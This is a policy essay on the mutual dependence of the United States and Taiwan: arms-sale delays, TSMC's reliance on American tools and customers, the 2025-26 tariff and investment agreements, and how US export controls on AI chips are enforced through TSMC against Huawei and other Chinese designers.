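President Trump has held back major weapons from Taiwan for months with little visible harm to the United States, even though American companies need Taiwan's chips more than ever. Taipei responded mildly. The presidential office thanked Trump for his support and pointed out that American law provides for the sales. In AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said the most Taiwan could do was to prepare, communicate and "make requests as much as possible".

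But Trump was delaying the weapons sale to bargain with Beijing. To put pressure on Taiwan, he would have to offer to release the weapons if Taiwan complied. Taiwan could do little to end the delay because it coun't provide what Trump wanted from China, such as larger purchases of American soybeans and pressure on Iran. If Trump gave up the sale in a deal with Xi, he could no longer offer the same weapons to Taipei in return for accepting limits on AI.

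Taiwan also depends on the possibility that American forces would fight for it. Wu and Lai report that in polls over the past five years, Taiwanese have been about evenly split on whether the United States would send soldiers if China invaded. China's leaders can't be sure either, and their doubt helps to deter an attack. A president could therefore do Taiwan great harm without cancelling any arms sales, just by stating publicly that the United States would stay out.

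### What TSMC needs from American companies

TSMC's sales in 2025 were about $122 billion. North American customers accounted for 74 per cent of them, or roughly $90 billion. That is about a tenth the size of Taiwan's economy, although some of the money pays for foreign machines and materials.

TSMC would struggle to replace its American customers. Nearly all the companies that order the largest and most expensive AI chips are American, and American export rules prevent TSMC from selling its best AI chips to China, the obvious alternative.

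TSMC and its customers also rely on American software. Engineers design chips for TSMC's processes using programs from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. They load in files that describe the transistors and wires TSMC can make, and the programs arrange billions of transistors and check that the chip will work and that the factory can print it. Without these programs, TSMC could keep making chips that were already designed, but it would soon stop receiving new designs. Washington showed how fast it can act in May 2025, when it told the three suppliers to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban about six weeks later as part of a trade truce, after China had restricted exports of rare earths.

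Taiwan's chip factories rely heavily on machines from three Californian companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research make equipment that lays down thin films and etches patterns into them, and KLA makes equipment that finds defects. Japanese companies make competing versions of some of these machines, but a factory that switched would have to requalify its process, because engineers tune each step to a particular machine.

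The lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, but ASML makes their light source in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. The source fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. The mirror that collects this light gradually gets coated with tin, so technicians have to clean or replace it regularly. If the United States stopped exports from San Diego, ASML would have trouble building new machines and, before long, keeping the old ones running.

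Nobody has tested how long a leading-edge plant could run without this support, but the experience of two Chinese memory-chip makers gives some idea. In October 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying Fujian Jinhua, which was just starting production. American engineers left, and within months the plant had nearly stopped. Yangtze Memory lost much of its American support in October 2022, when it was already producing in volume. It kept producing with stored parts and Chinese equipment, and later released more advanced chips.

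TSMC would be better placed than Jinhua because it is an established manufacturer, with stocks of parts and many Taiwanese service engineers living near its factories. It would be worse placed than Yangtze Memory in one respect, because no supplier in China or elsewhere makes a substitute for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A reasonable guess is that TSMC's newest production lines would start losing output within weeks or a few months, while older lines could run considerably longer. Work on the next manufacturing process would suffer almost immediately.

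Washington could not do all of this alone. The Dutch and Japanese governments control their own companies' exports, although many of their machines contain American parts. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. An American president who wanted ASML to disable them over a dispute about AI would first have to persuade the Dutch government.

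### AI exports and imported fuel

The AI boom has made Taiwan's economy more dependent on American spending. In June 2026, Taiwan's government expected growth of 9.64 per cent for the year, and exports were up by nearly 40 per cent (Iannone, 2026, *Taiwan’s ‘AI shield’ needs ASEAN*). AI servers alone were set to make up two-fifths of exports. Iannone calls the boom a "brittle concentration" because a handful of American cloud companies do most of the buying. The United States also became Taiwan's largest export market in 2025, taking nearly a third of its exports.

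The boom increases Taiwan's need for power, and TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity. Taiwan imports about 95 per cent of its energy, and gas provides close to half of its electricity. Gas is difficult to store, and the law requires importers to keep only about 11 days' supply. The war in Iran showed the danger of relying on imported gas, because Qatar had been supplying about a third of Taiwan's.

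China could exploit the same weakness. Its coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast in June 2026, and Arthur Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University told Wu and Lai that China now rehearses a blockade in more of its exercises. Taiwan's navy could not keep the sea lanes open for long by itself, so Taiwan needs American protection to keep making chips even if China never lands troops.

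The United States has lost one old source of leverage over Taiwan. In the 1980s Washington could threaten to stop supplying fuel for Taiwan's six power reactors, but Taiwan shut down the last of them in May 2025. Unless Taiwan restarts one, cutting off reactor fuel would do it no immediate harm.

### Could Taiwan withhold its chips?

Taiwan's government can legally restrict chip exports by requiring export licences for certain goods. If it refused licences for AI chips going to the United States, American data-centre construction would slow within months, and TSMC would lose the customers who pay for most of its new factories. TSMC's shares would fall, which would also hurt ordinary savers and pension funds because the company makes up more than 40 per cent of the value of Taiwan's stock market.

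Washington would then have good reason to stop exporting software and machine parts. Japan and Europe, whose companies also depend on American AI services, would probably blame Taiwan for starting the dispute. After the dispute ended, TSMC's customers would have a strong reason to pay extra for Intel or Samsung as a second source, an expense they have mostly avoided until now.

The military danger would be greater still, because Taiwan has no other protector. About a dozen small states recognise its government, and none of them could defend it. Japan has the strongest interest in Taiwan's safety, but it relies on the United States for its own defence and would be unlikely to fight China without American help. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN trade too much with China to confront it over Taiwan, and Iannone thinks Taipei would be naive to expect otherwise.

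Taiwan cannot credibly threaten to change sides, as weak allies sometimes could during the Cold War, because the only other side is China, the country it needs protection from. Still, Washington would worry if American pressure drove Taiwanese voters towards politicians who wanted an accommodation with Beijing, since that could bring TSMC under Chinese influence. Taiwanese officials could warn of this without threatening anything, which makes the warning more believable than a threat to embargo chips.

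### The restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has tried to use chips as leverage against another country at least once. South Africa cut its formal ties with Taipei in 1998 but let Taiwan keep a representative office in the capital, Pretoria. In 2024 it told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it downgraded the office to a commercial one. Taipei blamed Chinese pressure.

On September 23, 2025, Taiwan announced that in 60 days companies would need government approval to export 47 kinds of products to South Africa, including chips and memory. South African officials replied that their country supplies platinum-group metals, which chipmakers everywhere use. Two days after the announcement, Taiwan suspended the plan, saying South Africa had offered to hold talks.

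Pretoria had been ignoring Taiwan's requests to negotiate, and the threat got it to agree to talks about the office. In return, Taiwan dropped the restriction before it took effect, without getting the office's old status restored. South Africa was also about the safest target Taiwan could have chosen, because it buys few Taiwanese chips, does nothing to defend the island and had already taken Beijing's side. If Taiwan was this cautious with South Africa, it would probably be far more cautious with the United States.

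The episode suggests how Taiwan might retaliate against a larger country. A licensing rule lets officials delay some shipments, approve others and end the delays as soon as the other government responds. Taiwan could delay a few American orders this way and blame paperwork, with much less risk than an embargo would carry.

### Comparing the two dependences

Taiwan depends more on the United States than the United States depends on Taiwan, judging by what each could lose and whether it could recover. Without American protection, Taiwan could lose its self-government and many of its people's lives, and under Beijing's rule it would have little hope of regaining the freedom to make its own decisions. If the United States lost access to Taiwan's chips, it could lose much of its prosperity for several years and perhaps its lead in AI, which most observers measure in months, according to the Council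 on Foreign Relations article. However, it could eventually build more factories.

American companies would run short of chips within weeks or months if Taiwan stopped exporting them, but Taiwan would suffer the full effect of losing American protection only if China then attacked it or forced it to submit.

An attack on Taiwan would stop factories that American companies rely on. If abandoning Taiwan makes an attack more likely, it also makes the United States more likely to lose its chip supply. This is the strongest reply to the view that Washington still has all the leverage. Francois Wu made a version of this argument in September when he described both arms sales and Taiwan's chip industry as important American interests.

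A simple calculation shows how much the argument proves. The expected yearly cost to the United States is

increase in the yearly chance of a blockade × American loss from a blockade.

Bloomberg Economics put the American loss from a year-long blockade at about $1 trillion. If a complete withdrawal of American protection raised the chance of a blockade by 10 percentage points a year, the expected cost to the United States would be $100 billion a year, and few demands on Taiwan would be worth that. If delaying one arms package raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, which a president might well accept. These probabilities are invented to illustrate why a threat to abandon Taiwan can be hard to believe while a threat to delay its weapons remains credible.

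The calculation also assumes that abandoning Taiwan would lead to a blockade or a war. Beijing might instead use the American withdrawal to force a political settlement on Taipei that left the factories running. American companies could then keep buying chips for as long as Beijing allowed it. The United States would avoid the immediate $1 trillion loss, but China would gain leverage over the American AI industry, an outcome Washington would want to avoid almost as much.

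Even if the United States would never abandon Taiwan's factories, it could pressure Taiwan's government. Iannone argues that the silicon shield protects the world's access to the factories better than it protects Taipei's freedom to act. An American president could keep the navy ready to defend Taiwan and keep TSMC's chips flowing, but hold back a missile sale until Taipei agreed to register the chips.

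## A test case in tariffs and the demand to move chip production

The trade dispute of 2025 and 2026 is the best available test of what Washington can get from Taiwan while American AI companies depend on Taiwanese chips. The Trump administration wanted Taiwanese investment, lower Taiwanese trade barriers and a large part of Taiwan's chip production. Taiwan agreed to invest and to lower its trade barriers, but would not commit to moving a fixed share of its chip industry. Washington did not impose tariffs on most of the Taiwanese products that American AI companies buy.

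### From tariff threats to the 50-50 demand

A week after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on foreign chips. In March TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced beside Trump at the White House that the company would invest another $100 billion in Arizona.

On April 2 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every country, including 32 per cent on Taiwan, but exempted semiconductors. Within ten days he had suspended the higher rates to allow talks and had extended the exemption to computers and smartphones. He set Taiwan's rate at 20 per cent in August.

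These exemptions covered most of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Chips and information technology products, including AI servers, make up more than 70 per cent of those exports, according to cabinet figures in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). The reciprocal tariff fell mainly on traditional industrial goods and farm products, which make up a little over 20 per cent. Americans can buy most of those goods elsewhere, so their producers had good reason to want a deal.

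Trump kept open the possibility of a separate tariff on chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. In August 2025 he said the tariff would be about 100 per cent but would exempt companies that built factories in the United States.

The following month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the TV channel NewsNation that he had proposed to Taiwan a 50-50 split of chip production. He reversed the silicon shield argument, saying that if Taiwan made 95 per cent of the chips, the United States could not get the ones it would need to protect the island in a war. He did not say that Washington would leave Taiwan undefended if Taipei refused.

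Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the Taiwanese negotiators, said a few days later that her team had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not. Washington did not visibly punish Taiwan for refusing. The talks continued, and Taiwan's tariff went down when they ended in January.

### The January 2026 agreement

On January 15, 2026, the unofficial embassies of the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* presents it as a historic deal to bring chipmaking back to the United States. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip and technology industries, and Taiwan's government would provide up to $250 billion in credit guarantees to support them. In return, Washington would cut the tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per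 cent.

The two sums are very different commitments, so adding them, as some headlines did, overstates what Taiwan gave. A credit guarantee commits Taiwan's government to cover a lender's losses only if a company does not repay its loan. Lutnick also counted the $100 billion that TSMC had promised ten months earlier toward the $250 billion in investment. Focus Taiwan reported that the scale of the pledge still caused concern in Taiwan.

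Washington also promised Taiwan's chips its most favourable treatment under Section 232, although the final rates and quotas remained open. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a Taiwanese company building chip plants in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned output without paying the Section 232 tariff during construction. It would pay a reduced rate on imports above that limit. Once the plants were finished, the multiple would fall to 1.5.

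If TSMC plans American plants that can make 40,000 wafers a month, it can import the chips from 100,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction. After the plants open, it can import 60,000 wafers' worth, which with the 40,000 made in America also totals 100,000. A company that wants to supply all its American customers without paying the tariff therefore needs American plants for 40 per cent of what it sells them. The negotiators probably chose the multiples to match the administration's goal of meeting 40 per cent of American demand from domestic factories.

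A company that builds less than this pays more in tariffs. Lutnick had asked for a fixed division of production but got a financial incentive instead.

On the day of the signing he still said the objective was to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that companies that did not build there would probably face a 100 per cent tariff. This was much more than 40 per cent of American demand, because Taiwan's factories supply the whole world. In February Taipei called such a shift "impossible", according to a Reuters headline that the Stimson Center cites. Cheng said Taiwan's chip industry is an ecosystem built up over decades and cannot be moved.

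The same month, the two sides signed a second agreement, which dealt mostly with ordinary trade. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan agreed to remove or lower nearly all its tariffs on American goods and to remove other trade barriers. It also planned to buy about $85 billion of American gas, oil, aircraft and power equipment by 2029.

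### What happened to the deal

Later in February the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs Washington had used to obtain the deal, ruling that the emergency law behind them did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff on all countries under a different law, which allowed it only until July 24, according to 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*.

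Meanwhile, USTR opened two investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices. The first examined whether other countries were failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. It ended in July with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies, as Focus Taiwan's *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長* (2026) reported. Taiwan received the lowest rate, 10 per cent, which includes any normal duty. The total tariff on a product with a normal duty of 4 per cent is therefore 10 per cent, while a product with a normal duty of 12 per cent is still charged 12 per cent.

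For now, Taiwan's ordinary exports face a lower tariff than the 15 per cent it negotiated, but the second investigation could raise that tariff again. On November 25 USTR accused 14 economies of building more factory capacity than markets could support. It proposed 15 per cent for Taiwan, the same as for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, according to Voice of America's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). If USTR is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments, it may seek 25 per cent instead. Taiwan's negotiators say they are confident both sides will keep to 15 per cent. A public hearing is due on January 25, 2027.

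The Taiwanese policies that USTR calls unfair include industrial plans to support high-tech manufacturing, state-led research and government-backed industrial clusters. Much the same policies helped create TSMC. Yet 張 reports that USTR's proposed exemptions from the new tariff include semiconductor products, along with other goods that come under Section 232.

Legislatures have had less influence on the deal than the court. The Trump administration treated both agreements as executive agreements, which need no vote in Congress. Taiwan's government promised in February to submit them to its own legislature, where opposition parties have a majority. Much of the tariff relief has come through American decisions instead. 台灣好新聞 reported that since May, Washington has gradually introduced the preferential rates it promised on car parts, wood products and the metal in drone and aircraft parts.

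The court's ruling did not lead Taiwanese companies to withdraw. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes to the January deal. On December 4 Wei announced another $100 billion while Trump was visiting the Phoenix site. That could bring the total to $365 billion, according to Brie Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) for Fox Business. The White House called it the largest foreign direct investment in American history and promised more than 100,000 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). If the three $100 billion pledges since March 2025 all count towards the January agreement, TSMC alone has promised more than all of Taiwanese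 industry was supposed to invest.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Washington's threats. The ruling left Section 232 untouched, so TSMC still had a chip tariff to worry about. But TSMC was also short of capacity, its American customers wanted chips sooner, and Taiwan has limited electricity for new factories. TSMC would probably have built more plants in Arizona without any tariff, though perhaps not as many or as soon.

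### The exemption for data centres

The day before the January agreement, Trump imposed a much smaller chip tariff than he had been threatening for a year. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, describes a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow range of advanced processors, defined by their performance and memory bandwidth. Chips for American data centres are exempt, as are those for research, start-ups, repairs, consumer electronics, public bodies and civil industry. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, such as the Nvidia processors that Trump had agreed to let China have.

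The data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States almost tariff-free in the first half of 2026, according to Jingyue Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. A 25 per cent duty on those imports would have come to about $36 billion. Not all of the machines came from Taiwan, but most AI servers contain processors made by TSMC.

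American companies would have paid most of that money. A tariff hurts a foreign seller when customers can switch to another supplier, and buyers of AI processors have almost no alternatives. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated in June that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members would pay the tariff, so its estimate may be too high, but buyers would have few alternatives even if the losses were smaller.

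The exemption may not last. A Commerce Department report that would help decide its future was due on July 1, but Stan notes it had not appeared by late August. In September Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to making chips in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Taiwan's cabinet was still waiting for the tariff in late November.

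### What Washington got and what it did not

The table lists the main demands and tariffs and their status in early December 2026. The last column refers to the claim that American dependence on Taiwan's chips limits American leverage over Taiwan.

| Demand or tariff | Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in American factories | $250 billion from companies, plus up to $250 billion in state credit guarantees | Against |
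| Lower trade barriers and more purchases | Agreed in February 2026 | Against |
| A 50-50 split of chip production | Refused | For |
| 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip industry | Refused as "impossible" | Weakly for |
| Tariff on Taiwan's ordinary goods | 32 per cent announced, 20 imposed, 15 agreed, 10 in force | Against |
| Tariff on AI chips | 25 per cent, with data centres exempt | For |
| Broad chip tariff | Threatened since January 2025 but not imposed | For, so far |

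Taiwan made large concessions to the United States even though the United States depends on its chips, which suggests that this dependence does not make Taiwan immune to pressure. Washington got the concessions with a threat that did not interrupt the chip supply. It taxed Taiwan's other exports, which put pressure on Taiwanese industries that Americans could do without.

The exemptions are the best evidence on the other side. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on chips and charged 20 per cent on Taiwanese machine tools, but he exempted processors for American data centres. This fits the credibility argument, because carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States too much.

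The two refusals are less informative. Nobody could have moved 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip capacity by January 2029, so Taipei would have had to refuse however weak its position was. The 50-50 proposal had no public deadline or penalty, and Washington did not back it with its most powerful tools, such as restricting the American machines and software that TSMC needs or making arms deliveries conditional on the move. Taiwan's refusal shows that it could resist a proposal backed by tariffs, but not that it could resist all American pressure.

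Taiwan did not get a noticeably cheaper deal than Japan or South Korea, even though the American AI industry needs Taiwan's factories more than theirs. All three negotiated with the same administration and ended up with a 15 per cent tariff. Japan pledged $550 billion of investment, about an eighth of its annual output, and South Korea pledged $350 billion, about a fifth. Taiwan pledged $250 billion, more than a quarter of its output. The pledges are not quite alike, since Taiwan's companies choose their own projects while Washington has a large say in how Japan's money is spent.

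Taiwan's terms for chips were not exclusive either. In November 2025 the United States had promised South Korea that its semiconductors would get terms no worse than those in any later deal with a country whose chip trade was at least as large as South Korea's, which almost certainly meant Taiwan.

Taiwan did keep control over its newest technology. After TSMC's July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced processes on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). It also said it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States (Chuang, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*, 2026). The two positions are compatible as long as the Arizona factories remain a generation behind those in Taiwan.

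### Is Taiwan indispensable, a trap or a target?

In the Foreign Affairs essay of November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, drew on this dependence to argue that the United States cannot beat China to superintelligence alone. According to Voice of America's (2026) summary, Lin argued that the United States needs an advantage at every level of the industry, from energy and chips to models and applications, and that it needs Taiwanese companies because they turn American designs into products quickly and cheaply. He took the idea of a layered industry from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

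Lin was also answering Trump, who has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry and who complained during the midterm campaign that earlier presidents had failed to tax imported chips. Lin argued that Taiwan had helped the United States keep its technological lead by specialising in manufacturing. In the essay, Lin appealed to a shared interest and did not threaten to withhold anything. The data-centre exemption suggests that the Trump administration recognises that interest when American AI companies would have to pay the tariffs. But Taiwan still faced tariffs and investment demands despite being indispensable.

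Lyle Goldstein sees the same dependence as a danger for Americans. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, an opinion piece for Asia Times, Goldstein (2026) writes that TSMC's spending in Arizona could come to look like "a large bribe" meant to secure American military protection. Goldstein considers the investment good for American industry but argues that guarding factories in Taiwan can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China.

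Goldstein accepts that, in theory, a country with its own chip plants should have less reason to fight for someone else's. The worry makes more sense if the Arizona plants keep needing Taiwanese engineers, materials and new processes, because many American jobs would then also depend on Taiwan's survival. There is little sign so far that TSMC's investment has strengthened American support for Taiwan. The company added $200 billion to its American plans in 2026, while Trump held back Taiwan's latest arms package.

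If a president accepted Goldstein's argument and decided that Taiwan's factories were not worth a war, American leverage would grow, because Taipei would have more reason to believe a threat to abandon the island. Lin's argument would weaken that leverage, because a U.S. government that believed it could not win the AI race without Taiwan would hesitate to make any threat that put the partnership at risk.

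Lutnick's argument for the 50-50 split supports the view that Taiwan's dominance is itself the reason for the pressure. A government that depends on a single island for something essential has a strong motive to move production somewhere safer, especially when a hostile power claims that island. The Stimson Center reports that the administration's forceful approach has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less and doubt the silicon shield. The center itself is more hopeful because it expects joint investment in AI to bind the two countries more closely while Taiwan still makes most of the chips.

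This third view best explains the sequence of events. Because the United States depends on Taiwan's chip industry, Washington aimed its largest demands at that industry but exempted the industry's AI products. Taiwan's dominance gave it some protection from immediate harm but also brought pressure to move chip production. That protection should weaken as factories open in the United States.

Chip dominance has not brought Taiwan full diplomatic standing either. It is still only a "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica, the supply-chain declaration that Washington launched in December 2025. When Taiwan endorsed the declaration in January, American officials hinted that it might sign later, according to the Stimson Center. The number of signatories rose from 14 in April to 25 in November, with the European Union and Germany among the newcomers. Some signatories probably don't want to sign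 a formal document alongside Taiwan for fear of offending Beijing.

Taiwan has to deal with the group mainly through Washington. This does Taiwan little harm while the declaration consists of general principles, but it would matter more if the members began to agree on binding rules, because Taiwan would have to rely on American officials to argue its case.

### From factories to limits on the industry

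The concessions Taiwan made were easier to accept than most AI limits would be. TSMC will own the plants it builds in Arizona and sell what they make, so even an unwelcome investment can earn money, whereas a cap on chip production would reduce its sales. Taiwan's leaders could tell voters that the Arizona plants were part of TSMC's expansion, but they could hardly describe a cap that way. In this respect, a cap is more like the 50-50 split Taipei refused than the $250 billion it accepted. A register of AI chips would be much closer to what Taiwan conceded, since it would not require TSMC to sell fewer chips or move production.

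Trump exempted data centres because his administration wants American companies to build as many as they can. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence of how a president would act if they wanted AI limits badly enough to accept fewer chips. They would be a much better guide if Washington wanted to limit Taiwan's own AI work while American companies kept buying every chip they could get.

Taiwan also satisfied part of Washington's demands with announcements. Lutnick counted an old TSMC pledge towards the new total, much of the later investment has no firm schedule, and the credit guarantees may never cost Taipei anything. Trump could celebrate a record figure long before anyone had built the factories. By contrast, a promise from Taiwan to respect a cap on AI chips would achieve nothing by itself. Inspectors would have to count the chips TSMC made every month, and Washington would need a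 way to respond if TSMC exceeded the cap.

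## Enforcing AI chip controls on other countries through Taiwan

Since 2020 the United States has repeatedly told TSMC which companies it may not supply, and TSMC has complied. These export controls are the closest thing so far to enforcing AI limits through Taiwan. But China never agreed to them, and American chip companies often gain from them.

### How an American rule reaches a Taiwanese factory

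The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export rules. Its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, has several versions for different targets. Each version puts a product under American law only if the product meets one condition about how it was made and another about where it is going or who will get it.

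A chip from Taiwan passes the first test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the main equipment in the factory is. TSMC's advanced factories are full of Californian machines, so in practice almost all their chips qualify. The version for AI chips also has a performance threshold, measured as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

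Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip packs that performance into a small area.

The second test differs more between versions. In the version aimed at Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, it depends on whether Huawei is involved in the deal. In the version for AI chips, it depends on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. A chip that meets both tests is under American jurisdiction even if it is shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, and the exporter needs a BIS licence first. For AI chips going to China, BIS has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant has an unusually good case.

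A company that ships without a licence risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods and technology. It barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in April 2018, and within a month ZTE had stopped most of its operations. The US government lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion.

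BIS does not need an order from Taiwan's government for any of this because it deals directly with TSMC, which has factories in Arizona, shares traded in New York and production lines that depend on American suppliers. This is a large practical difference from the nuclear case, where American officials had to get Chiang Ching-kuo to give the orders.

### Huawei loses its supplier

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. TSMC kept making Huawei's processors. At the time, the listing covered foreign-made products only if American parts and technology made up more than a quarter of their value, and TSMC's chips fell below that threshold.

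BIS closed this gap on May 15, 2020, by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed. TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after that day. In August, BIS widened the rule to nearly any chip made with American technology, so Huawei could not buy chips designed by other companies instead. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, when the May rule's grace period for chips already in production ended.

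Huawei provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 to 6 per cent in the fourth, but total revenue rose by about 4 per cent. Apple, AMD and other customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make, and took the capacity Huawei had lost.

Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry. The American rule had set Huawei's phone business back about three years, and had also given SMIC a major customer with no other foundry to turn to.

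### AI chips, and what turned up inside Huawei's

The controls on AI chips began on October 7, 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the original package covered advanced processors, computers containing them and chip manufacturing. It also included a new version of the foreign direct product rule, so TSMC had to check its Chinese customers' AI designs as well as Nvidia's exports. C.C. Wei, then TSMC's chief executive, told investors that month that the effect on the company would be limited and manageable.

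A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they were buying. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* notes that the 2023 changes also gave foundries new warning signs to look for in their customers' designs.

Some chips got past the controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had told Washington about the problem and cut off a customer. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and Huawei had all of them.

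If that figure is right, the failure was very large. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these chips, so two million would be enough for a million processors, before any losses in packaging. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. At that rate, the supply from Taiwan would equal about five years of Huawei's own output. Kessler had a reason to present Huawei as weak, and other estimates were higher, but even at twice his rate the TSMC chips would be a substantial stockpile.

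*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical methods for enforcing AI rules, explains why chip controls are prone to failure. The controls work only if someone can confirm who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop banned companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. TSMC similarly warned in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips.

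Nuclear inspectors in Taiwan had the same weakness, since they needed an informant to find the plutonium plant. Similarly, an outside laboratory discovered the Huawei chips after TSMC had already shipped them.

### Foundry customers under suspicion

Within weeks, in November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop making AI chips at 7 nanometres or below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS followed with a general rule for all foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as one of two rules that the Biden administration issued in its last days to close off China's access to advanced computing. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere, but the Trump administration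 never enforced it.

Under the foundry rule, a foundry must assume that any logic chip made at roughly 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. Previously, it had to look for signs that a design was restricted.

One way to clear a chip was to show that a trusted company had designed it. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. No firm from mainland China is on it. Companies from Taiwan and from many American allies could also get temporary trusted status while they sought approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026, to apply.

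A foundry or an approved packaging company could also clear a chip by certifying that the finished product was too small to be a powerful AI processor. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, estimated as

transistors per square millimetre × area of the chip.

TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reached the limit at around 330 square millimetres. A typical phone processor is about a third of that size. A large AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have some 72 billion transistors, exceeding the limit.

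This second way mattered most to Chinese designers, because none was on the approved list. Even after the November 2024 order, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish under what arrangements TSMC had made those chips.

BIS largely closed this route on November 19, 2026. TSMC can no longer clear an affected Chinese customer's chip by checking its technical details, and has told staff to halt such orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. Chinese designers will generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC will also check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, even when the order comes from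 a subsidiary in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. Samsung has also suspended some Chinese orders, so Chinese designers can't move their orders from Taiwan to South Korea.

TSMC changed its practice within about a day of the rule taking effect. Publicly, it said only that it would comply "as applicable".

### The penalty that has not come

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the chips found in Huawei's processor. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would mean the chips were worth at least $500 million. Neither Washington nor TSMC appears to have announced a fine or a settlement since then.

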